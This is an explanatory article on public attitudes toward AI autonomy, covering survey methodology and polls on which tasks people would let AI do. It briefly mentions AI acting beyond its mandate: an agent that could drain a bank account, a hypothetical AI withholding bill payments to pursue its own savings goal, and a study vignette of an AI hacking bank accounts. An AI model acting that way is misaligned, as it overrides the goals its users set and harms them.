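# What the public wants from AI autonomy and how those preferences are shifting

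## What AI autonomy means and how surveys measure support for it

AI autonomy is how much an artificial intelligence system does or decides without a person's approval. For a long time the question mostly concerned narrow software, such as a program that scores loan applications. It now also covers assistants that can book a flight, pay for it and write to the hotel about a late arrival. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults in the United States have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call, without human supervision, on matters like hiring, loans or parole. Pollsters and psychologists have been trying to find out where people draw the line between using AI and letting it decide. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing exactly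 what they asked and who answered.

### What an agent does, decides and aims at

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for someone. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, experts convened by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, add that such a system perceives and acts on its surroundings and uses tools when needed. They use "agentic AI" only for several agents that divide a job and work on it for long periods with little supervision.

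An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something developers choose. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple calculating tool that runs unattended in the background has plenty. So a person who turns down an autonomous agent does not necessarily doubt its skill.

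Autonomy in a poll question can mean that an AI carries out a task, makes a final decision, or chooses goals. An AI carries out a task when it fills in a form, sends a message or moves money. A final decision is one that takes effect, unlike advice or a draft. Choosing goals means deciding what to pursue, not only how to reach an aim that a person set. An AI can easily have one of these kinds of autonomy without the others. For example, an agent told to buy a particular train ticket carries out a task but decides almost nothing and doesn't choose its goal. A program that rejects a loan application makes a final decision without carrying out a task or choosing its own goals.

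Autonomy scales often don't include AI that sets its own goals. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, humans own the goal at every level. The software first takes over execution, then planning, and at the top levels the interpretation of the goal. Interpreting a goal can be hard to separate from setting one, since an agent told to "sort out my finances" has to work out much of what its user wants. Most polls also leave out goal-setting and cover AI acting or deciding without approval, so a large majority against AI deciding alone is not, by itself, evidence of what people think about AI that sets its own goals.

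### Four levels of control

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) provides a usable scale for the final decision. It surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and about as many in the summer of 2023. Respondents picked the best way to make each of seven decisions, from spotting fake news to releasing a prisoner. The four answers below (respondents could also say they did not know) also apply to routine matters such as an electricity bill.

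| Level of control | What the answer meant | Paying an electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Only a human decides, with no AI involved | You read the bill, compare it with last month's and pay it |
| Human with AI help | A human decides after advice from the AI | The AI points out that the bill is a third higher than usual and suggests a complaint; you decide whether to pay |
| AI with possible human intervention | The AI decides, but a human always checks and steps in if necessary | The AI decides to pay; you look at each payment and can stop or reverse it |
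| AI alone | The AI decides independently and automatically | The AI pays, and you may never look |

The third level is stricter than its name suggests, because the Swiss wording had a human *always* check. Someone who lets an agent pay the bills and skims the bank statement once a month falls between the third and fourth levels, and the questionnaire had no option for that person. It also did not separate approval, where the AI waits for a yes before it acts, from human review, which can also come after the decision has taken effect. Feng and colleagues make finer distinctions, sorting agents by whether the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

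At all four levels, the person sets the goal, which is to pay the electricity bill. An AI that set its own goals might decide, unasked, that the household should save more, and hold back bill payments to build up a deposit. Baumann and colleagues steered respondents away from imagining such systems by telling them to think of ones in use today, such as Siri or facial recognition, and not of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They concede that this may have made worries about more advanced AI look unrealistic. The share choosing "human alone" still rose between the two waves.

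### Users and affected people

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. A woman who has an agent negotiate the price of a car is a user. She picked the tool, she can give it a ceiling, and she can walk away from the deal. Now suppose she applies for a job and the employer's software decides whether she gets it. She requested nothing. The employer is the user and she is the affected person, who bears the result and may never have agreed to the arrangement. An approval button does not help her much either, because the employer holds it. (The car dealer is an affected person too, and a question put to the buyer leaves him out.)

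The polling firm YouGov included both cases in one list in June 2026. Of its American respondents, 28% would definitely or probably let AI negotiate a major purchase for them without human oversight, and 55% definitely would not let it decide whether they got a job. These figures are not directly comparable because the first measures support and the second measures firm opposition. The items also differ in who uses the AI as well as in what it does, and ranking tasks by popularity hides that difference.

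Research in this field also often uses two terms from psychology. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement or advice to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to advice when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm than when the same advice is labelled as human. Both terms primarily concern advice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) argues that delegating a whole task is different from taking advice, because the system may plan and act on the person's behalf.

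### Who answers the questions

In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, posts letters to randomly selected home addresses, and nobody can sign up uninvited, as its head of methods explains in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*. In opt-in panels, by contrast, people sign themselves up through adverts or reward sites. The firm then sets quotas for groups such as women and pensioners, and weights the answers until the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, education and past vote. This works as long as the volunteers in each group think like the people in that group who didn't volunteer.

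Survey samples often do not match the public closely enough. For *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels in 2021, then compared the answers with 28 facts from official data. The probability-based panels differed from the official figures by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was about 11 points, based on a slightly shorter list of facts.

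Much of the trouble with opt-in surveys comes from people who click through them for the reward and tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 10% of the 11,114 Americans in a 2024 opt-in survey said they had visited the International Space Station. Before any screening, 7% answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen unrelated questions. Removing people who said "yes" to trap questions like the space station one cut that share to 1%, but some nonsense answers to an open question remained. Keeping only people who could be matched to voter records instead raised the share from 7% to 12%, because this mostly removed honest people who preferred not to give their address.

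Respondents who say yes to everything will also say yes to letting an AI do things, so they should inflate acceptance in polls about AI, most of all among the young. YouGov uses an opt-in panel. Nothing shows that its panel is as bad as the ones Pew tested, but its finding that 18% of adults under 30 have an ongoing friendship with a chatbot deserves more caution than the finding that 55% refuse to let AI decide on their job application, because the friendship question measures a rare behaviour in a young group.

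Probability samples also have a weakness, because very few people respond. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for a July 2026 survey of 3,488 people. Addresses are drawn at random, but people choose whether to join and stay. All three probability panels in the 2021 test overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, probably because civic-minded people are more likely to take part. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, conclude that random recruitment is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. They have a possible conflict of interest because they work for a firm that sells both kinds of survey, but the 3% response rate gives their argument some support. Pew's own head of methods acknowledges that the two kinds give similar results in some cases, such as when a poll only measures what all adults think about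 a topic. It therefore seems reasonable to give opt-in national totals some weight and to be much more suspicious of opt-in figures for small groups.

The website Android Authority polled readers of its articles about OpenClaw, an AI agent that works directly on a person's computer, on whether they would give such a system full access. *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line* (Horne, 2026) reports that about 70% refused and a quarter would agree if someone secured it properly. The voters were people who read about AI agents on a gadget site and chose to vote, and some had just learned there how attackers can hijack an agent. A poll of such a self-selected group is not a guide to public opinion, however many people vote.

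### What the margin of error leaves out

YouGov's list of tasks went to 1,126 people. For a simple random sample of that size, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,126) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

The 0.5 stands for an even split, where sampling error is largest, and the 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true figure in about 95 samples out of 100. YouGov publishes a margin of 3.8 points rather than 2.9, almost certainly because of weighting. CBS News (2026) printed the formula for a poll it ran with YouGov, in which the margin grows as the weights become more uneven. The heaviest respondent in that poll counted fifty times as much as the lightest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania reports a similar correction for its summer 2026 AI survey of 1,320 adults, which raises the margin from about 2.7 points to 3.48.

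With a margin of error of 3.8 points, the share who would let AI negotiate for them is about 24% to 32%, rather than exactly 28%. The margin for under-30s is wider, around 8.5 points, because they make up only roughly a fifth of the sample, and many reported differences between age groups are smaller than that.

The margin of error describes how far one sample is likely to stray from the average result of the same method repeated many times. If the method is biased, that average is biased too. CBS News notes in its small print that the margin excludes selection bias. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs international consultations on AI, heard from 1,103 people in 69 countries in one round, about 16 per country. The formula gives a margin of three points for this group as well, but the figure is meaningless because the participants are not a random sample of any population.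 The organisers say the consultation is not a nationally representative poll.

The margin of error also doesn't account for question wording. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), asked 2,200 people whether military policy should require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill. Of these, 53% said "definitely" and another 20% said "probably". In *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, 79% said a human should always make the final decision. Approving a strike that a machine proposes is not quite the same as making the decision. The samples and dates also differ, so the gap between 73% and 79% cannot be attributed to the wording. But even from ARI's question alone, a headline writer could report either 53% or 73%, a difference of 20 points, when the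 sampling margin is about two.

The two problems make each other worse. Langer Research (2026), a polling firm, cites a study by Pape and Price in which wording swayed answers more in opt-in panels, where more respondents were inattentive, than in probability panels.

### Experiments and deliberative polls

Scenario experiments test the effect of wording directly. Researchers write several versions of a story, randomly assign people to read different ones, and compare the answers. Wheeler and colleagues wrote 45 tasks in nine areas of life and gave each of 289 American adults one randomly chosen task per area. This is a good way to learn whether people would rather delegate travel booking than a medical question, but a poor way to estimate what share of Americans would, because everyone in the sample had already used AI.

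A design of this kind can also separate the parts of autonomy that polls combine. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told three groups of about fifty people a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In one version the human orders the hacking; in another the human only asks for money and the AI picks the method; in the third the AI also chooses the goal. On a scale of 0 to 100, average blame for the AI was 47 in the first version, 74 in the second and 73 in the third. Blame rose sharply when the AI chose the means, with no detectable further effect when it also chose the goal. The study used only one story about one crime, and it measured blame after a disaster rather than willingness to allow the system in the first place.

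Deliberative polls address another weakness of surveys, which is that many respondents have barely thought about the subject. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in 1988. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the same questions again, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* *People Shaping AI* describes a poll on AI agents that the lab ran in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India.

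The lab holds that the changes show what the public would conclude if it had the chance to become informed. That claim depends heavily on the briefing being fair. Companies that build or use agents, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the 2025 forum, while academics and non-profit groups vetted the material. A control group helps with a narrower concern, that opinions changed because of the news rather than the discussion. The lab used control groups in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, where 202 people from across the country discussed rules for decision-making algorithms in October 2025.

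All these methods record stated preferences, not what people do when an agent offers to take over a chore. Baumann and colleagues list this among the limits of their survey and suggest field experiments in which people interact with working AI systems in ordinary life.

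## Four readings of what the public is saying

Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if an AI tool were proven more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, reads the result as a lack of trust in AI. He may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Some respondents may think that reading a scan is a doctor's job however good the software gets. Others may not mind who reads it as long as somebody can catch mistakes. Some had probably never considered the question before the poll.

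Researchers and companies use the same four explanations for public opinion on AI autonomy in general. The labels "fixed limits", "familiarity", "safeguards" and "weak opinions" are shorthand, and several of the people cited below give evidence for more than one explanation.

### Fixed limits

On the fixed-limits view, the public rejects AI in some decisions because people think humans should make them, however good AI becomes. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers survey, comes close to this view when she says that people seem to draw the line at unsupervised AI decisions that significantly affect human lives. She adds that using a tool is different from trusting it fully, which would explain how AI use can rise while support for AI parole decisions stays tiny. Roughly half of her respondents wanted no AI at all in such decisions. But Ognyanova doesn't say whether people would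 still object if AI got better, and her word "unsupervised" is also consistent with the safeguards view.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a pair of psychological studies, provides better evidence that some refusals are permanent. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. A single underlying attitude also best explained their views on four different applications. The paper's explanation is that moral intuition comes first and the reasons follow. If so, a better safety record would not win these opponents over. However, they are a minority, and people cannot always predict what would change their minds.

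The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley, who asked Americans to imagine AI that did various jobs better and more cheaply than humans. People still rejected it as clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Friis and Riley connect this to worries about dignity and betrayal, and to moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. Someone who goes to a priest in grief presumably wants to share it with another person, so making AI more accurate wouldn't meet that need.

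In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) defend a permanent limit without citing any polls. They rank systems by how much control people give up, and call an agent fully autonomous only if it can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They argue that risk grows with each step up the scale. Errors build on one another, an agent with access to a bank account could drain it, and developers who no longer control which code runs cannot prevent every security breach. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would outweigh the added risk. Some people hope that AI with general human-level abilities would end hunger or climate change, but Mitchell and colleagues respond that humans should keep some control of such a system too. They also cite a 1980 incident in which computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet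 missiles heading for North America, and people found the error only by checking one warning system against another.

This argument is about danger, and Mitchell and colleagues aren't very worried about semi-autonomous agents. It could justify banning one kind of agent, but it doesn't show that people think only humans should make hiring or parole decisions.

A limit could also apply to goals rather than decisions. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) discusses a principle under which humans choose whether and how to delegate, and AI pursues only objectives that humans have chosen. Conn points out that many people are happy for a car to find the route but may not want it to pick the destination. Someone could accept this principle and still let AI make every hiring decision, as long as people had set the goal.

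### Familiarity

People who hold the familiarity view think the refusals reflect doubt and inexperience, and will fade as AI improves and people use it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives a blunt version of this view in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He says people trust other people far more than AI, even where this is irrational, and would want a human doctor even if an AI doctor were better. He expects society to take much longer to get comfortable with AI making decisions than AI takes to get good at making them. The consultancy EY is more confident. In *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), it treats public acceptance of autonomous AI as settled and asks only how fast it will spread.

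Altman and EY both have a commercial interest in AI adoption. In the same interview, Altman says OpenAI could reasonably take a fee when someone books a hotel through ChatGPT, although he doubts that bookings are the best way for the company to make money. EY advises businesses on adopting AI. If public reluctance is temporary, companies can build now and wait for customers to become willing, whereas a fixed limit on what people will accept would permanently close some markets.

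Academic research gives the view some independent support. *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) found that people's preferences about a given kind of decision depended on whether they had already encountered computers making it. Some interventions that imitated this exposure also made participants more receptive. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, since people who like computers may simply encounter more of them. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, reports that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about themselves in a range of scenarios, largely for practical reasons.

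Friis and Riley's survey also supports the familiarity view. The share of occupations in which the public supported automation nearly doubled when AI clearly outperformed humans. Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) summarises Riley's research as showing that resistance comes from concerns about feasibility rather than ethical objections about devaluing human labour. That seems right for most jobs but does not easily explain the resistance to automating clergy and therapists.

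Evidence from real use comes mainly from AI companies. Anthropic examined millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users more often let the agent continue without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it before gaining much experience, which would make the experienced users more trusting than the average beginner would become.

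People can also give AI more control without wanting to. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Altman resolved not to give OpenAI's coding agent full access to his computer, but did so within two hours. He fears that agents are so convenient, and fail so rarely, that society will "sleepwalk" into trusting them before anyone has built the necessary security. If he is right, rising use of agents is poor evidence that people's wishes have changed.

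### Safeguards

EY's report also says that people "don't resist autonomy, they resist losing control". This is more or less the safeguards view, which is that people accept autonomy where they can approve, correct and undo what the AI does. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* states this view most fully. It treats people's hesitation as a demand for responsible design rather than a rejection, and suggests that people may embrace agents under "recoverable conditions". About eight in ten participants preferred agents that ask first in high-stakes settings, even if that makes them slower, and many wanted automatic refunds when an AI makes a financial mistake.

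This view helps explain differences that accuracy can't. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, the buyer can return them. If an agent with the same error rate pays a fraudster or forwards someone's medical history, the mistake may be impossible to undo. Someone could reasonably welcome the first kind of autonomy and refuse the second without having any opinion on whether machines should make decisions.

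The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports a similar result from its November 2025 forum. Participants were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but were open to it if there were privacy protections or if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the same account. Companies that want to sell agents for banking or health have a reason to like this result, since adding an approval button costs much less than staying out of the market. But the participants had deliberated first, so their answers are harder to dismiss as uninformed.

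Safeguards also require effort from the user, as the Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, and an agent that constantly asks for permission saves little work. A bigger problem is that the view can become too flexible. If a human who examines every case and can change every result counts as a safeguard, then nearly any refusal to let AI decide counts as a request for safeguards. To avoid this, the view has to predict that people will accept AI making the final decision in at least some serious matters once they can appeal or undo it.

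### Weak opinions

The remaining possibility is that many people have no settled view for the other three readings to explain. The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for this in 1964. Interviewers had put the same policy questions to the same Americans three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side as they had two years earlier, when coin tosses would have produced 10. Suppose that a share *s* of people hold a firm opinion and everyone else answers at random. The share who take the same side twice is then

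*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 2 = 0.65, which gives *s* = 0.3.

On that assumption, only three in ten people had a real opinion. The others gave what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers with no stable opinion behind them.

Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had gradually changed their minds for good reasons, the second answers would have predicted the third better. A mixture of people with firm views and people answering at random would produce the pattern he found, and this explanation fitted one question, on the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity, almost perfectly. Bad questions could not fully explain the changing answers, because answers to the same questions were much steadier among people who had raised the subject themselves elsewhere in the interview.

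The political scientist John Zaller built an influential model of how political elites shape what people tell pollsters, but he later conceded that he had understated the force of some opinions. Elites cannot easily shape these opinions, and citizens may be unable to put them into words in a survey. For example, someone may be quite certain that a machine shouldn't decide her parole and still give a clumsy answer to a question about "AI governance".

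The weak-opinions view has plenty to work with in the case of AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, from a research centre on AI policy, warns that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and that AI is itself a shifting concept. The blog post Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* looks at two polls from 2025. Ipsos found Americans evenly split on whether AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more concern than excitement. Interviews with 500 adults suggested that respondents were picturing different things when they heard "AI". (The two results are also compatible, because a person can expect equal benefits and drawbacks and still worry.)

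People also know little about AI. Respondents to the Rutgers survey judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, no better than guessing. Daily users did hardly better, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. But people can know whether they want AI to judge them without knowing how it works, just as most patients can't explain how a scanner works but can still have a firm view on who should read the scan.

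Random answers cannot explain the most lopsided results either. Rutgers let people choose between no AI, AI that assists and AI that makes the final call. People choosing at random would pick the last option a third of the time. Fewer than one in ten respondents picked it, so at most about 30% can have answered at random. This check would not detect whether the wording pushed respondents toward the same answer. To find that out, researchers would have to reword the question or interview the same people again.

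### Where the readings part

| Question | Fixed limits | Familiarity | Safeguards | Weak opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which feature of a task triggers refusal? | Judging a person, or work that needs human care | Novelty and doubt about AI's skill | Harm that nobody can stop or undo | Whatever the wording brings to mind |
| Does approval satisfy people? | For errands; otherwise only if a human really decides | For now, until it becomes a nuisance | Yes, if they can use it in practice | It depends on how the pollster describes it |
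| Is refusal about performance or principle? | Principle | Performance | Control, which accuracy can't replace | Often no settled reason |
| Does the pattern hold across countries? | The central refusals recur | Gaps follow experience with AI | Gaps follow trust in whoever must put errors right | Gaps change with translation and sampling |
| Does use change wishes? | For errands, but not for the central refusals | Yes, towards more autonomy | People approve less but still want to be able to step in | Answers become firmer, in either direction |
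| What authority do the wishes have? | They justify lasting limits | They justify temporary ones | They should decide which controls agents must have | Little, until people are better informed |

The easiest way to tell whether people want fixed limits or safeguards is to compare their reactions to serious but reversible tasks and trivial but irreversible ones. For example, an AI might reject a job application, with a quick appeal to a human available, or buy non-refundable concert tickets. People who want fixed limits should object more to the rejection, while people who mainly want safeguards may object more to the purchase.

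To separate concerns about performance from objections on principle, researchers can ask people for their reasons. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) sorts written answers into cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, which treats some acts as right or wrong in themselves. But people may make up a reason after the fact. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment in which about 1,500 Americans instead state how much better AI would have to be before they would support it. The scenarios vary in subject, such as autonomous weapons or AI judges, and in whether a human oversees the system. Someone with a fixed limit should say that no improvement would be enough. If oversight greatly reduces the improvement people demand, that would favour the safeguards view.

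Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. EY attributes the greater acceptance in what it calls "Pioneer Markets" to experience and training, but people who already like AI are also more likely to use it and take courses on it. The Collective Intelligence Project finds that the oversight people ask for often varies with whether their society leans towards trusting institutions or technology. Separating these explanations would require following the same people as AI becomes part of their lives.

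It is also unclear whether using an agent changes what people want from it. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), a small study of an agent that helps organisers with planning and email, participants grew more comfortable delegating most tasks as they used it, but not emails that clarify something for the recipient. This result partly supports both the familiarity view and the fixed-limits view. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* calls for studies that track whether people keep the same boundaries after an agent succeeds or fails.

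No survey can settle how much authority these wishes should have, since people may firmly hold an opinion that is unjust to those it affects, or be unsure about something that still matters. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues for listening to ordinary people because large technology companies may otherwise overlook their concerns in the pursuit of profit. *Worse Than Human?* makes the more modest claim that policymakers must consider what consumers think, even if they end up overriding it.

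## Which tasks people would hand over and which they would not

YouGov's June 2026 poll covers many tasks involving money, travel, work and children in the same format, so comparing the answers should help to show what, if anything, about a task makes people refuse AI. All 1,126 respondents said whether they would let AI do various things "without any human review or oversight", and parents and workers answered extra questions about their children and jobs.

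| Task | Who answered | Definitely would not let AI do it |
|---|---|---|
| Be their child's main friend or companion | Parents | 69% |
| Fly a passenger plane they are on | All adults | 65% |
| Decide whether they or a coworker lose their job | Workers | 61% |
| Watch their child when they can't | Parents | 60% |
| Decide their child's medical treatment | Parents | 58% |
| Drive them and their family on the highway | All adults | 57% |
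| Choose military targets and fire weapons | All adults | 57% |
| Represent them in a legal dispute | All adults | 55% |
| Decide whether they get a job they applied for | All adults | 55% |
| Decide whether they get a raise or promotion | Workers | 49% |
| Monitor their productivity and report to their manager | Workers | 43% |
| Evaluate their job performance | Workers | 42% |
| Assign their daily tasks and set their schedule | Workers | 31% |

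YouGov's write-up mentions the lack of human oversight only for the questions that everyone answered, so some parents and workers may have imagined a human overseeing the AI. These groups are also smaller, so a gap of a few points between two rows means little.

Acceptance is low even for the most popular tasks. The top choices among the tasks YouGov asked everyone about were negotiating the price of a major purchase and handling calls and messages, which 28% would definitely or probably allow, followed by deciding on the respondent's own mortgage or loan, at 25%. Parents were more open to some uses, with 46% willing to let AI monitor their child's phone and alert them to problems, and 39% willing to let it grade schoolwork.

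Whether people would hand over a task to AI depends at least as much on how often they use AI as on the task itself. Among people who use AI tools at least daily, 52% would let AI negotiate a major purchase for them, compared with 8% of people who never use them. For choosing the news they see each day, the figures are 47% and 4%. Among workers, 69% of daily users would let AI assign their tasks and set their schedule, compared with 14% of non-users.

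Part of this gap is probably a survey artefact, because respondents who click "yes" to everything will report both using AI daily and accepting whatever the pollster suggests. The gap also doesn't show that using AI makes people more accepting, since people who like AI use it more.

### When AI can help without deciding

YouGov's respondents could only accept or refuse AI working alone. Rutgers researchers also gave their respondents the option of using AI in a supporting role. They surveyed 5,154 adults online through the market research firm PureSpectrum between 5 July and 1 August 2026, using quotas and weighting rather than a random sample.

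Besides hiring, loans and parole, the survey asked about college admission and who gets priority for a medical procedure. For each of these five decisions, fewer than one in ten people wanted AI to have the final word, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all. For hiring, 34% wanted AI in a supporting role, compared with 26% for parole. The parole shares add up to less than 90%, so at least a tenth gave some other answer, presumably that they didn't know. Also, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. Only about half wanted no AI in hiring, so many people who would allow it still want applicants to know.

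People are much more willing to let AI help with medical scans. If AI read scans more accurately than humans, 81% of Quinnipiac University's respondents would want to rely on both AI and a human, 14% only on a human and 3% only on AI. As in the Rutgers survey, very few people would rely on AI alone, but few would exclude it either.

Few people want AI to act entirely alone, even when there is little to lose. In a 2026 Accenture survey reported by the retail trade publication Chain Store Age, 32% of consumers would let an agent make the final choice of what to buy, within limits such as price, as long as they made the payment themselves. Only 9% would let it shop autonomously and complete the purchase. Full autonomy seems to be about as unpopular for shopping as it is for parole when people can choose a middle option, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

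Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) covers a different range of tasks. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas. Pew used a probability sample, so its totals deserve more trust than those of YouGov or Rutgers. However, a "role" can mean anything from checking spelling to making the decision.

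| Area | Big or small role | No role at all |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% | 12% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% | 13% |
| Searching for fraud in benefit claims | 70% | 15% |
| Developing new medicines | 66% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% | 22% |
| Supporting people's mental health | 46% | 36% |
| Selecting who serves on a jury | 33% | 47% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 27% | 60% |
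| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 19% | 66% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 11% | 73% |

No more than 35% wanted AI to have a big role in any of these areas, including weather forecasting. Many refusals also aren't about autonomy, since an AI can advise someone about God without doing or deciding anything. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 adult citizens, similarly found that 54% would not allow AI tools to provide medical information, even without a definitive diagnosis, while 27% would. Far more people, 81%, told Quinnipiac they want AI to help read their scans. The difference is probably that Quinnipiac's question included a human alongside the AI, while someone who asks a chatbot about a lump has only the chatbot's answer.

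### One loan decision, two results

A quarter of YouGov's respondents would let AI decide on their loan, which makes lending one of the most acceptable uses of AI in that poll. Rutgers began its survey six days after YouGov finished and found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on loans. The gap of more than 15 points is too large to be sampling error, since YouGov's margin is 3.8 points and the Rutgers sample is over four times as large. Public opinion is also unlikely to have changed that much in a week.

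One difference between the surveys is that YouGov asked people about their own loan application, while Rutgers asked about loan decisions in general. Someone with good credit might welcome a quick automated answer for herself but still dislike banks treating everyone this way.

The answer options probably matter more. YouGov asked only how willing people were to let AI decide without human oversight. A person who would like AI to help a loan officer has no option that matches her view, and may say "probably would" because she doesn't mind AI in lending. In the Rutgers survey, she can say that AI should assist.

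A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Rutgers' published summary gives no figure for AI assisting with loans, so suppose it was the same as for hiring, 34%, and that 9% chose the final call. If a share *x* of the people who prefer assistance would tell YouGov that AI can decide alone, then

9 + 34*x* = 25, which gives *x* ≈ 0.47.

Nearly half of them would have to accept an arrangement they don't prefer. This is possible but seems high, so other differences probably contributed. Careless respondents may have contributed, because someone who says "yes" to everything counts as accepting AI in YouGov's poll, whereas Rutgers' options contain no obvious "yes". The samples also differ, because YouGov polled only citizens and weighted them partly by past votes.

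The Rutgers figure better shows how many people want AI to decide on loans, because respondents could choose a middle option. YouGov's figure is closer to how many would tolerate it. A headline writer could use YouGov's 25% to claim that Americans are warming to AI lenders, or the Rutgers survey to claim that they reject them, but most people in both surveys did not want AI to decide alone.

### What AI users would delegate

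Polls of the general public tend to focus on dramatic cases, such as flying planes and deciding parole. Wheeler and colleagues asked about more ordinary tasks, most of which an agent would do on the respondent's behalf. Each of the 289 participants rated one task from each of nine areas of life, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The survey software picked each task at random from a set of five.

This is a repeated-measures design, in which the same people answer the same questions several times. A participant who wants AI to do everything therefore raises the average for all nine areas and doesn't make travel look better than finance. The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Answers ranged from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

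| Area | Average, from 0 to 4 | One of its five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Finding and booking flights and hotels |
| Communication | 2.37 | Translating documents or conversations |
| Learning | 2.26 | Making flashcards and quizzes |
| Household | 2.09 | Adjusting lighting and temperature |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling unused subscriptions |
| Work | 1.96 | Reviewing job applicants |
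| Physical health | 1.95 | Suggesting explanations for symptoms |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Drafting stories or articles |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Writing in a journal |

Most areas average close to 2 ("a moderate amount"), and only mental health is far below the rest. The averages don't show how much people disagreed. In personal finance, 17% wanted AI to do the entire task and 19% wanted it to do none. The areas also combine different kinds of tasks, with physical health including workout plans as well as symptoms. Each task received fewer than 60 ratings on average, so Wheeler and colleagues did not rank the tasks individually.

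Mental health may have scored low because some of its tasks, such as keeping a journal, lose their main purpose if an AI does them, rather than because people think AI would do them badly.

To find out what goes with a wish to delegate, Wheeler and colleagues fitted a statistical model that takes account of the area of life, the task and traits of the person such as age and income. Leaving those out, it is

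preference = 0.47 × trust in the AI + 0.20 × wish for the AI to lead + 0.16 × has used AI for this task + 0.07 × expected savings − 0.08 × fear of lost fulfilment.

Prior use is 0 or 1, and the other four are answers on five-point scales. Moving four steps from no trust to complete trust raises preference by about 1.9 points (4 × 0.47), more than twice the gap between travel and mental health. Moving from no worry to extreme worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling lowers it by only about 0.3. Some of this is close to circular, because people who want AI to do a task will usually also say that it should lead. It is also unclear from the model whether trust makes people delegate or people who want to be rid of a chore persuade themselves to trust the AI.

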